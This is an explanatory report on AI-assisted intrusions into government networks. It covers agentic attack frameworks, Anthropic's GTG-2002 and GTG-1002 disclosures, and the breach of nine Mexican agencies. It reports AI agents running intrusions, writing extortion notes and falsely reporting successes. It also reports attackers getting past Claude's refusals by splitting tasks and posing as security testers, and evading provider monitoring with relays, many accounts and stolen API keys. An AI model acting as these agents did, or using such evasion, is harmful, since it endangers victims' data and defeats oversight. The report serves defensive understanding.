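# AI-assisted cyberattacks on public-sector systems: what documented breaches reveal about the defence of government networks

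## How network intrusions work, what AI adds, and how investigators can tell

An AI-assisted cyberattack is a break-in to a computer network in which the attackers leave part of the work to an AI model. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can write, read code and, when connected to software tools, choose actions. Accounts of such attacks first appeared in 2025, and government bodies have been among the victims from the start. The breach of nine Mexican government agencies began that December. A year later the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which directs the defence of civilian federal networks, reported "numerous incidents" in federal agencies, in state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and in critical infrastructure.

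CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) uses the term "agentic offensive framework" (AOF) for software that lets AI agents automate stages of a network intrusion. CISA judges that these frameworks let attackers work faster and try more victims and routes, but do not change the techniques they use or the weaknesses they target. If that is right, most of what a reader needs to know to follow an AI-assisted breach is how an ordinary one works.

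### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion starts when attackers choose a target. Sometimes they want one organisation's secrets, but often they search for any organisation with a certain weakness and attack whichever they find.

The attackers then look for exposed systems, which are any of the target's systems that can be reached from the open internet, such as the public website, the login page for staff who work from home, or a forgotten test machine set up years ago. They try to learn which software and version each system runs.

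Initial access is the first entry into the victim's network. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) covers ARTEX, an open-source AOF that criminals began using in 2026, and lists the entry methods investigators had seen. These include stolen and weak passwords, web applications with programming mistakes or no login check, and trusted connections from suppliers whose systems the attackers had already entered. Attackers can also use a zero-day, a software flaw for which no fix exists when they first use it, but most of the methods on the FBI's list rely on ordinary mistakes.

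The first account an attacker controls, which may belong to a web server or a single clerk, rarely has many rights. Attackers therefore look for privileged access, which is control of an account with administrator rights, and often get it by finding a password stored in a file. Moving from the first compromised machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement, and copying data out of the network is called exfiltration.

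*Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (2026), by Microsoft researchers Maniath and Jasmin, describes an intrusion at an unnamed internet provider that shows several of these stages. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the attackers worked through a custom-built web application on one server and found login details for a database. About seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered, the attackers were querying subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers. Within 13 minutes they had planted web shells, small scripts that let an outsider run commands on a web server, on three neighbouring machines. Direct connections to the outside failed, so they found another machine inside the network with a different route and set it up as a relay. Data collection, the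 spread to other servers and the work on the relay overlapped.

Enumeration and exploitation are the slow parts of such an intrusion for a human team. Enumeration means listing the target's machines, accounts, software and permissions. Exploitation means making a weakness work against a particular machine, which rarely succeeds on the first try. Both take many small trials, and a skilled person has to interpret each result. According to the FBI, these are the time-consuming phases that AI agents now automate. In one intrusion it lists, scripts catalogued more than 110,000 entries in the victim's directory of users and machines. Some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

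### What an AI agent does

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, which it uses to carry out a task over many steps, reading each result before choosing the next step. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) uses IBM's definition, a system that can "accomplish a specific goal with limited supervision".

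The mechanism is a loop:

1. A person gives the agent a goal in ordinary language.
2. The model proposes an action, such as checking whether a server responds.
3. The surrounding software runs the action and returns the result to the model as text.
4. The model takes that result, together with the goal and the record of earlier steps, and proposes the next action.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the agent reaches the goal, runs out of budget or meets an obstacle it cannot get past. An AOF supplies the software around the model. ARTEX, for instance, contains no model, so its users connect it to one from an outside developer.

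Attackers have used automated scripts for decades. A script follows a fixed list of steps, and when one fails in a way its writer did not foresee, the script stops or carries on uselessly. The loop can instead use the failure to choose its next step. After database logins failed at the internet provider, the operation switched to other accounts and service names. When a small program for extracting network addresses could not handle variations in the text, the operation repaired it. The framework in that case was CyberStrikeAI, a platform built for authorised security testing. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes it as able to revise a tool's settings and try again without the operator stepping in. It can also run several agents at once, which would explain the overlapping work.

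But the loop also makes the attacker easier to detect, because an agent that tries many things generates a lot of suspicious activity. The FBI warns that ARTEX's traffic may well set off alarms, though the attackers may finish before anyone responds to the alarms.

### How much of the work the AI does

News reports tend to use "AI-powered" for three quite different arrangements.

An attacker may use AI only as an adviser, asking a chatbot to explain an error message or write a piece of code, then carrying out the attack by hand. The chatbot never connects to the victim's network. Its help can make a mediocre attacker better, but the attack still moves at the pace of one person.

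The AI may instead carry out steps under direction. An agent runs the scans and tries the logins, while a person reads the findings, corrects the agent's mistakes and makes the important choices, such as the next objective. This lets one operator do far more in an evening.

In the most automated attacks, a person sets the goal and the AI runs most of the stages that follow. The security company Check Point viewed ARTEX from inside attackers' control panels. Its *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reports that attackers can set an objective and leave the agents to find and exploit weaknesses, "often with very little human involvement". People still choose the victims, pay for the servers and decide what to do with the stolen data, so these attacks are not fully autonomous.

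Real operations switch between these arrangements. An attacker may let agents search for a way in, then take over by hand once the agents find something valuable. Decipher says of the attack on the internet provider that a human may have guided it while the individual steps ran at machine speed. The arrangement matters to defenders because it determines how many victims one attacker can handle at once and whether the attack pauses while the attacker sleeps.

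### The official term "super intelligence"

American government documents from late 2026 use a different term for the same technology. CISA and the FBI both write that AOFs use "super intelligence (SI) agents". This wording reflects a change in official vocabulary, not a claim that the attackers have more advanced technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, replaces the term "artificial intelligence". The order applies to the executive branch's letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

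The order gives "super intelligence" the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), concluded that the order changes federal terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers. AI developers, by contrast, typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both the old and new terms on the web pages of the same departments. In an official account of a breach, "SI" therefore means AI of any level of capability.

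### The standard defences

Since the techniques are familiar, so are the defences. Each works against particular stages.

Patching means installing the fixes that software makers publish for known flaws. It blocks one common kind of initial access if the fix is installed before an attacker uses the flaw. Patching does not stop an attacker from logging in with a stolen password, so organisations add strong login checks. These usually take the form of multifactor authentication, which requires users to supply something besides the password. CISA asks for versions that resist phishing, so that users cannot mistakenly give the second proof to a fake login page.

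Two other measures limit what intruders can do once they get in. Least privilege means giving each account and program only the access its job needs, so that an attacker who takes over a web server does not also gain control of the payroll. Segmentation means dividing a network so that a break-in to one part does not open the rest. Both make lateral movement harder, but they are tedious to maintain because new projects keep bringing requests for exceptions.

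Endpoint protection is software on individual computers that detects and blocks hostile activity. According to the FBI's notice, AI agents tried several methods of moving to the servers that control a whole network's accounts, and endpoint protection blocked them. But the agents also listed which Windows machines lacked one well-known endpoint product. If an organisation protects nine computers in ten, an attacker who patiently checks all ten will probably target the unprotected one.

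Logging means recording who did what on which system. CISA advises agencies to send these records to a separate platform, out of an intruder's reach, and to have staff watch them for bursts of activity and for security tools that have stopped reporting. Logs do not stop an intrusion by themselves, but they let defenders notice it and investigators reconstruct it afterwards.

Faster attacks weaken some of these defences more than others. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) describes the change in speed as "from days to minutes", and adds that AI speeds up defence as well as attack. A barrier between two parts of a network works equally well against fast and slow attackers, but a log that an analyst reads on Monday morning is much less useful if the attack began and ended on Saturday. Even if CISA is right that the techniques have not changed, a routine that relies on people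 noticing attacks in time may no longer protect an organisation.

### Why public bodies are easy to attack

The FBI found ARTEX especially effective against systems that get less security attention than an organisation's main applications: supplier portals, staff applications, legacy services, connections to third parties, and programs that individual departments built for themselves. The FBI was writing about organisations in general, but a typical government probably has all of these.

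Governments run old systems, some of which no longer receive security fixes, because replacing them is expensive and services such as benefits offices cannot close during the move to new software. Governments also include many small bodies, such as town councils, school districts and rural water boards. These may hold sensitive records and run essential services with one or two technical staff, or none, and may share a network with larger, better-protected bodies. Contractors do much of the technical work, and their accounts give attackers another way in.

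Tax offices and licensing authorities have much less freedom than private firms to take a risky service off the internet, because citizens have to be able to reach it. Every online form is a program that somebody must maintain, and the agencies behind these forms hold large stores of personal data that the law often obliges them to keep. At the internet provider, the operation moved from counting and sampling records to joining subscribers' details across several services. An intruder could do the same with an agency's tax, health and residence databases.

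### How investigators establish that attackers used AI

A victim's own records are seldom enough to establish whether an attacker used AI, because a command that reaches a server looks much the same whether a person typed it or an agent produced it. Investigators therefore depend on evidence from elsewhere, some of which is far better than the rest.

The company that runs the model usually has the best evidence. Its logs can contain the attacker's requests, the model's replies and the results returned by tools, in order and with timestamps. An analyst can use them to work out which decisions the attacker made and which the model made, and so place the case on the scale from adviser to autonomous agent. But a provider's logs cover only its own service. The FBI found that the most common models on attacker-controlled ARTEX installations were Chinese, above all DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family.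 American providers' logs would not show that activity, and no provider has logs when attackers run an open model on their own hardware. The model's replies also sometimes include false reports of success, so investigators still have to check the logs against the victim's systems.

Providers also choose what to publish, and generally publish summaries. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), part of a series from the company's threat intelligence group, covers misuse of Google's own model, Gemini, alongside tools from outside the company. Google can check the Gemini cases against its own records, but for the rest it has to rely on much the same evidence as any other investigator.

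The next source of evidence is files that attackers lose or leave behind. Saved conversations between an attacker and a model can be nearly as useful as a provider's logs, apart from whatever the attacker deleted. Recovered attack code is harder to interpret. In *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts*, Trent (2026) points to long explanatory comments, which human attackers rarely write and language models routinely add. His main example is JadePuffer, a ransomware operation documented by the security company Sysdig in mid-2026, in which code comments explained why the agent was prioritising certain databases. Trent regards such traces as increasingly reliable signs that an autonomous agent drove the operation, but this overstates what comments alone can show. They are good evidence that a model wrote the code, though a person could have asked a chatbot for it and run it by hand. Comments containing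 reasoning about the particular victim's databases are stronger evidence, because the model must have had information from inside the network. Attackers who know what investigators look for can also remove comments or plant them.

Attackers sometimes leave their servers' control panels open to the internet. Check Point counted 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and open to the public when it looked. A panel with its task history intact can show an attack from the attacker's side, but a panel without that history is weaker evidence. Microsoft tied the internet provider's case to CyberStrikeAI because the compromised machines had been communicating with a server that displayed a CyberStrikeAI console. It cautioned that the link "doesn't show how each action was performed", or how the operator and the AI divided the work. A count of installations can't be read as a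 count of attacks, since it includes tools that may be in lawful use for security testing and misses attackers who hid their panels. The software on a server can also change. Within about a month, the attackers in Microsoft's case had replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified ARTEX, so an investigator who looked after that would not have seen the tool they used earlier.

None of this identifies the attackers. Attribution, the judgement about who carried out an attack, needs separate evidence and a stated degree of confidence. It is harder when the attackers use a tool that anyone can download.

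Officials' statements carry weight because an agency such as CISA works inside victims' networks and may have seen evidence that it cannot release. Its alert of 30 November 2026 is the clearest official confirmation that AOFs have reached federal, state and local government in the United States. But outsiders would find the alert almost impossible to check, because CISA named no victims, did not say how many "numerous" meant, and did not explain how it had established in each incident that an AI framework was at work. Such a statement is a good reason to believe that the attacks are happening, but it is weak support for any conclusion about what the AI did in them.

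Speed alone is the weakest evidence of AI use. The attacker reached three more servers in thirteen minutes, but scripts can also move quickly, as can a person who arrives with a stolen password and a map of the network. Microsoft noted, in a passage that Decipher quotes, that its timings covered only the activity it had observed and left out any preparation. Adaptation is stronger evidence. Dozens of small corrections, each fitted to the failure before it and made while several lines of work advance together, are difficult for a script to produce and exhausting for a person. Even so, investigators can only conclude that AI was probably used. Microsoft's researchers described seven further attacks, on governments, retailers, railways and other infrastructure operators, which Geller (2026), in *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms*, calls "likely AI-enabled".

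A slow attack does not rule out AI either. An attacker who only takes advice from a chatbot leaves nothing unusual on the victim's machines, so nobody will count the case as AI-assisted unless the provider notices or the conversation comes to light. The public record therefore probably over-represents attacks in which agents took many conspicuous actions or someone left the control panel unsecured.

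## The first disclosed campaigns, August to November 2025

In February 2024 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted five state-affiliated groups of hackers among its users, according to the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*. They had mostly wanted translations, background research and help with simple code, so the AI had only an advisory role. In August and November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed two campaigns in which attackers had given Claude Code, its coding agent, tools for breaking into networks and left much of the work to it. Anthropic found both campaigns through its own monitoring and named no victims, so the public account of them comes almost entirely from the company whose product the attackers misused.

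### GTG-2002: data theft and extortion

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal operation that the company labelled GTG-2002. One criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic described the operation as "potentially affecting" them, so some may not have been breached.

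The criminal used Claude Code to scan thousands of VPN gateways, the devices through which staff connect to an office network from outside, and to sort possible ways in by country and technology. The criminal seems not to have targeted governments in particular, so an agency could become a victim simply because its gateway was among those scanned.

Once inside a network, Claude Code looked for databases and for the servers that control user accounts. It extracted passwords and advised the criminal on gaining more rights and reaching other machines. It also wrote malicious programs and disguised them as ordinary software. Some early disguises failed, which suggests that endpoint protection worked at least some of the time, but Claude Code then produced others. Anthropic did not say whether any victim escaped because endpoint protection blocked a program.

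The stolen material included patient records, Social Security numbers, bank details and a defence contractor's export-controlled documents. The criminal threatened to publish it instead of encrypting the victims' files, as ransomware gangs usually do. Claude Code sorted the data, worked out from each victim's finances how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that included the victim's own figures. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of two or three days, although Anthropic's summary of the case also mentions higher demands. The company did not report whether anyone paid.

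Anthropic gave differing impressions of how independent the AI was. In August it wrote that the criminal had used Claude Code to make "both tactical and strategic decisions". In November, comparing the case with a more automated one, it wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop" in the earlier campaign. Both statements can be true of a person who sits at the keyboard and usually accepts the agent's suggestions. The campaign is best classed as one in which an AI carries out steps under human direction.

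Anthropic did not publish enough detail to identify the public bodies among the 17 victims, and it gave neither their number nor their countries. The most specific information is in a sample of the agent's reports, which Anthropic labelled as simulated. The sample concerns a "government financial institution" and lists citizens' records among the things the criminal wanted. It shows what kind of document Claude Code produced, but it is poor evidence about any particular agency.

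Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical details with partners. It also began building a classifier, a program that would automatically flag this type of activity.

### GTG-1002: espionage

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a second campaign, which it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), released in November, states that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into "a handful". The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported that at most four intrusions succeeded.

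The group had built a software framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked like ordinary security work on its own, and the operators claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms. Most of the tools were standard open-source programs for security testing.

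Anthropic gave two examples of how Claude and a person divided the work. In the first, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, find a flaw and write code to exploit it, while a person took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack. The flaw was a server-side request forgery, a programming mistake that lets an outsider make a server send requests, sometimes to systems the outsider cannot reach directly. In the second, Claude took two to six hours to log in to a database with stolen credentials, copy account details, create a hidden account for later use and sort the results. The person needed five to twenty minutes, mainly to approve which data to take.

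People still made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, approved each move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and decided which data to copy and keep. In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

The best-known number from the case is Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The company based it on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, but did not publish the calculation. Its full report applies the percentage to "tactical" work, meaning the individual steps of the intrusions, while its shorter post applies it to the whole campaign. Neither seems to count building the framework. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the operation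 and that people did it (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). If it is included, the AI's share of the work was probably smaller. Klein also estimated that one operator with Claude did what would otherwise take a team of about ten, which is easier to interpret than the percentage.

Anthropic also corrected the speed it had reported. Its post first described "thousands of requests per second", which it changed a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. That is still faster than a person could type, and Anthropic could also read the requests.

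Claude made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Klein told the Journal that Claude sometimes claimed access to an internal system it had not entered. The operators therefore had to check its results, which is one reason people stayed involved.

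### Which governments, and who was behind it

Anthropic said that government agencies were among the organisations the group breached, but did not name them or their countries. If the Journal's figure of four breached organisations is right, at most two or three were government agencies, since technology companies were also among the victims. Anthropic told the newspaper that the US government was not among the victims, but would not say whether the group had targeted any part of it.

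*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) is the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of a hearing in December 2025. Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, testified that the targets were "foreign governments and global companies". Representative Magaziner called the campaign an attack "against our country". Some of the global companies may well have been American, but nothing Anthropic disclosed indicates a breach of an American public body.

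The attribution to China is hard for outsiders to assess. The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* noted that Anthropic had not at first explained it. Klein later cited overlaps with earlier Chinese groups in infrastructure and behaviour, and targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. Graham added that the operators kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for Chinese national holidays. Working hours are suggestive, but an attacker can imitate them. The overlap in infrastructure would be much better evidence, but Anthropic did not publish it. The company said it had high confidence in the attribution, and the Chinese embassy in Washington denied involvement.

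### The dispute over the November report

Many security researchers criticised the November report, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise, which are the internet addresses, file fingerprints and similar traces that other organisations can search for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". The Stack collected similar reactions, including one from a specialist who asked how a response team was supposed to recognise an AI agent in its network and found almost nothing in the document that anyone could verify. The Stack also noted that the security company Volexity had published indicators in October, when it reported that a group with suspected links to China was using language models.

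Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. Graham told Congress under oath that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This answers part of the complaint, but town councils and hospitals outside those agreements still had no way to check whether the same group had attacked them, and independent researchers could not test Anthropic's conclusions.

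The other complaint was that Anthropic had exaggerated the AI's independence. Its post called the campaign the first large cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited the company with disclosing the case, but pointed out that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the results were. The House committee was more cautious than Anthropic's post, calling the operation "partially autonomous" in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Klein himself told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

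Some critics doubted that the attackers could have got so much out of Claude. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, the security specialist Dan Tentler asks why models would give attackers what they want 90 per cent of the time when other users struggle. But Anthropic's percentage measured the share of the work Claude did, not how often it obeyed. Seun Ajao, a data scientist at Manchester Metropolitan University, told Live Science that the story was plausible but probably overstated. He found some details convincing, including the splitting of the attack into small tasks, the invented findings and the low rate of success. A company that wanted to advertise its model would have had some reason to leave those details out.

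Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models "out of existence". Anthropic did have political aims. Graham asked Congress to keep advanced chips away from China in the same testimony in which he described the campaign. Those aims are a reason to want independent evidence, but they do not show that Anthropic's account was false. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted attention. Graham said the spies used American models because they were the best available.

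Later cases settle part of the argument. The breach of nine Mexican government agencies began in December 2025, a month after the report. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from that month to August 2026, reports that GTG-1002's working method had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. In one case, AI agents working for a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours and did nearly all of the work. This account again relies on Anthropic's own reporting, but Check Point saw much the same division of labour inside the ARTEX control panels, without using Anthropic's logs.

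The sceptics who doubted that an agent could run most of an intrusion were therefore wrong. Those who objected to the language had a better case, because even in the 2026 operations people set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. That is a reason for caution about the claims of full autonomy made later that year. The two sides hardly disagreed about novelty, since Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. However, one operator could now attack more targets at once.

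The critics were also right about the missing evidence, and Anthropic's later practice came closer to what they had asked for. Its 2026 report includes indicators of compromise for several groups and, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, snippets of attackers' code and prompts. Anthropic still did not name public-sector victims. It reported that Russian-linked spies had stolen more than 300,000 national identity records after taking login details for a VPN device, but identified the victim only as a North African government technology authority. The group's agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product recognised it, so a published list of file fingerprints would soon have been outdated.

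### What a provider and a victim can each see and stop

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 through the classifiers and pattern-matching rules it uses to monitor its models' use. One of these systems alerted human investigators within two weeks of the first attack they could confirm. The investigators spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as they found them, so some accounts may have stayed open for about three weeks after the attacks began. The response came too late to protect the first victims, but it probably prevented some later attacks.

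Graham gave Congress several reasons for the delay. The group hid its location behind a private network of relays and spread the work over many accounts, so no single account showed the whole attack. Its questions also resembled those of legitimate users. Magaziner suggested flagging any request for help finding vulnerabilities, but network defenders routinely make such requests, and a provider that blocked them all would mostly block defenders. Providers have to look for suspicious combinations of requests instead, which take time to accumulate.

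An AI provider can see an attack from the attacker's side, which a victim cannot. One of the 30 targets might have noticed odd traffic on its website, but it had no way of knowing that the same operator was attacking 29 others. Anthropic could see the operator's instructions, the list of targets and Claude's summaries of stolen data. It could interrupt work against all the targets at once by closing the accounts, and warn organisations that had noticed nothing.

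But a provider has no control over the victim's network. After a ban, the attackers still have the passwords and data they took, along with any hidden accounts they created. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, and those teams may not have needed Claude. Only the victim can change the passwords, remove the hidden accounts and fix the flaw. The victim's records can also show how much data the attackers took.

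The victim also has a chance to stop the attack earlier. In *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, the research firm Forrester argued that the inhuman rate of requests made tools for spotting automated traffic more important. A website can limit such traffic without knowing whether an AI or an ordinary script is behind it. Inside the network, Claude tried stolen credentials on one system after another, which leaves a trail of logins that an organisation can spot if it keeps the records and has someone to read them.

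In 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the most common use was writing malware and similar tools, which 67.3 per cent of the accounts had attempted. There may be fewer than 832 attackers behind these accounts, because one group can hold many, as GTG-1002 did. The total also excludes any misuse that Anthropic missed.

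Attackers also found ways to make bans less effective. Some stole API keys, the credentials that give a customer's software access to a model and link its usage to the customer's bill. One political hacker used only stolen keys for a month. When a key is stolen, the provider sees the attacker's activity under an innocent customer's name, and blocking the key interrupts that customer's service as well as the attack. The customer may be the first to notice the theft, for example from unexpected charges.

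Attackers can also switch to another company's model or run one on their own computers. Graham warned Congress in December 2025 that if China had models as capable as the American ones, "we simply won't see the attacks coming". The preference for Chinese models among ARTEX's users has since confirmed part of that warning. No American provider can ban those attackers, so the agencies they target have to stop them without that help.

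## Nine Mexican government agencies, December 2025 to February 2026

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker used two commercial AI models to break into nine Mexican public bodies, including the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and four state governments. This is the best-documented AI-assisted attack on a government, largely because the main evidence came from outside the companies that ran the models.

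Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, were trying out new ways of observing hackers online when they found publicly accessible material from the attack, including long conversations between the attacker and Claude. The company published an outline, *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play*, on 24 February 2026 and a technical report, *A Single Operator, Two AI Platforms, Nine Government Agencies*, on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records*. The security company SOCRadar summarises the technical report in *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026).

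Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) contrasts this recovered record with the GTG-1002 disclosure, which outside researchers disputed because it contained no indicators of compromise. Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026) reports that a second security company, Dragos, analysed 350 files from the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility and found that the vast majority were malicious scripts written by AI.

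The saved conversations are better evidence of how the attacker and the AI divided the work than of what the attacker stole. They show the requests and the commands that followed, but a model's output can describe successes that never happened, as Claude's did in GTG-1002. The totals of stolen records are therefore less certain, and several of the agencies deny that anyone broke in.

### How the attack unfolded

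The attacker began preparing in November 2025, according to SOCRadar, and had an organised project with written instructions for the AI before touching any live system. The first victim was the Servicio de Administración Tributaria (SAT), the federal tax authority.

Claude at first refused to help. It warned that the requests looked malicious and objected to the attacker's instructions to erase traces of the work. "Specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags," it replied, in a transcript that Gambit gave to Bloomberg, quoted in The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026). The attacker got past the refusals, and about 40 minutes after the first one, Claude was running commands on one of SAT's public-facing servers. During this early phase, it revised an attack script eight times in seven minutes.

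Anthropic told Bloomberg that Claude also refused some requests later in the campaign. The refusals may have slowed the attacker, but they did not stop the operation. An attacker can keep asking, and nobody at the target learns when a model refuses.

The attacker used the first server to obtain administrator rights, collect passwords and move through SAT's internal network. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Bloomberg that the attacker wanted as many government identities as possible and asked Claude which other agencies might hold them, with questions such as "Where else can I find these identities?" Some of the nine agencies may therefore have been attacked only because they held identity records.

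By the end, the attacker had installed a program in SAT's systems that looked up taxpayers in several government databases on request. Another program used the results to produce forged tax certificates. The certificates contained real, current details, so a bank or official comparing one with the tax authority's data would probably have found nothing wrong.

Accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. Bloomberg reported in February that it lasted roughly a month, and Gambit Security wrote that the attacker reached all nine institutions within a month of the first intrusion. The April report extends the activity to mid-February, for a total of about seven weeks. These accounts are compatible if the attacker spent the last weeks inside networks they had already breached.

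### What each AI model did

The attacker used Claude Code to scan systems, write and correct attack code, look for ways to gain more access rights, and run commands on the victims' machines. The attacker followed along while it worked and typed the next request.

Journalists generally wrote that the attacker turned to ChatGPT for further help. According to SOCRadar, the attacker used a purpose-built program to access OpenAI's GPT-4.1 through an API, the connection that OpenAI offers to software developers. The program collected technical information from each compromised server, such as its settings, running software and stored login details, and sent it to GPT-4.1 for analysis. It covered 305 of SAT's internal servers and produced 2,597 structured reports. Simpson said that these reports identified which internal systems the operator should attack next and which credentials to use.

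Reading configuration data is one of the dullest parts of an intrusion, and it normally limits how much of a large network one person can understand. A skilled analyst who spent half an hour on each of those reports would need more than seven months of full-time work to finish them. The task did not require a very advanced model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, the model used, in April 2025 and had newer flagship models by the time of the attack.

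The attacker could then use GPT-4.1's findings in the next session with Claude. According to SOCRadar, this cycle made the operation faster and more focused. Claude carried out steps under the attacker's direction and also explained systems the attacker didn't know.

Claude Code generated about 75 per cent of the commands that ran on victims' machines. Over 34 sessions the attacker wrote 1,088 prompts, and Claude ran 5,317 commands in response, about five per prompt. This percentage is clearer than Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in GTG-1002, because anyone with the logs can count commands. But it gives listing the files in a folder the same weight as opening a database of taxpayers. The remaining quarter presumably came from the attacker's typing and from scripts.

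The operator was also active throughout the Mexican attack, writing an average of 32 prompts per session. In the whole GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six major decisions. Many of the 32 prompts were probably small corrections, so the two figures are not quite comparable, but that many prompts does not suggest an attack that ran by itself. The operator chose the victims and the data, while the AI did most of the typing and reading.

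### What the attacker took

The summary by SOCRadar gives these losses for the nine bodies:

| Public body | Data taken or systems reached |
|---|---|
| SAT (federal tax authority) | 195 million taxpayer records; 52 million directory records; credentials for the whole internal network; access to 305 servers |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records; hundreds of judicial records; thousands of employees' credentials |
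| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records; 3.6 million property-owner records; millions of population-registry entries |
| Jalisco state government | 50,000 patient records; 17,000 records of domestic violence victims; the system that runs the state's virtual servers; 37 database servers |
| National Electoral Institute (INE) | 13,800 voter-card records |
| Michoacán state government | 2.28 million property records; 2,000 user accounts with readable passwords |
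| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records; 5,000 records of suppliers' bids |
| Tamaulipas state government | Control of the directory that manages user accounts |
| Mexico City health department | An email server |

Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the 195 million taxpayer records cannot represent 195 million living people, although Gambit Security called them "identities" in February. A tax register also contains companies and people who have died, and it may contain duplicates. The civil registry's total may also exceed the number of people recorded, because one person can have separate records of birth, marriage and death.

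Bloomberg reported that the attacker stole 150 gigabytes in all. That averages about 300 bytes for each of the nearly 490 million records for which the table gives exact or approximate totals, which is enough for a name, a tax number and an address but probably not a complete tax return. The "detailed tax records" in Gambit's post may therefore be less detailed than the phrase suggests. However, the 150 gigabytes was a February figure and may not cover everything that the April report counted.

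Gambit also changed its figure for civil records. The February post listed "295 civil records", almost certainly omitting the word "million", while the April report put the civil registry's loss at about 220 million.

At the electoral institute, the attacker copied 13,800 voter-card records. Gambit estimated that the attacker could have accessed tens of millions more, but did not find that the attacker had taken them. News that voter data was stolen could easily lead readers to think the attacker took the whole electoral roll.

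Jalisco's 17,000 records on victims of domestic violence are a tiny fraction of the total stolen, but their loss may be the most dangerous. They could help violent former partners find their victims, which is a graver harm than the fraud that a stolen vehicle record can enable.

What the attacker did with all this remains unclear. Check Point Research describes the operation as financially motivated, and a system for forging tax certificates fits that. But in February, Gambit did not yet know whether the attacker had used the stolen identities.

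### How many agencies, and how many attackers

Some early accounts reported more victims. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, counted ten government agencies and a financial institution. *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, reported at least ten agencies, including the financial institution.

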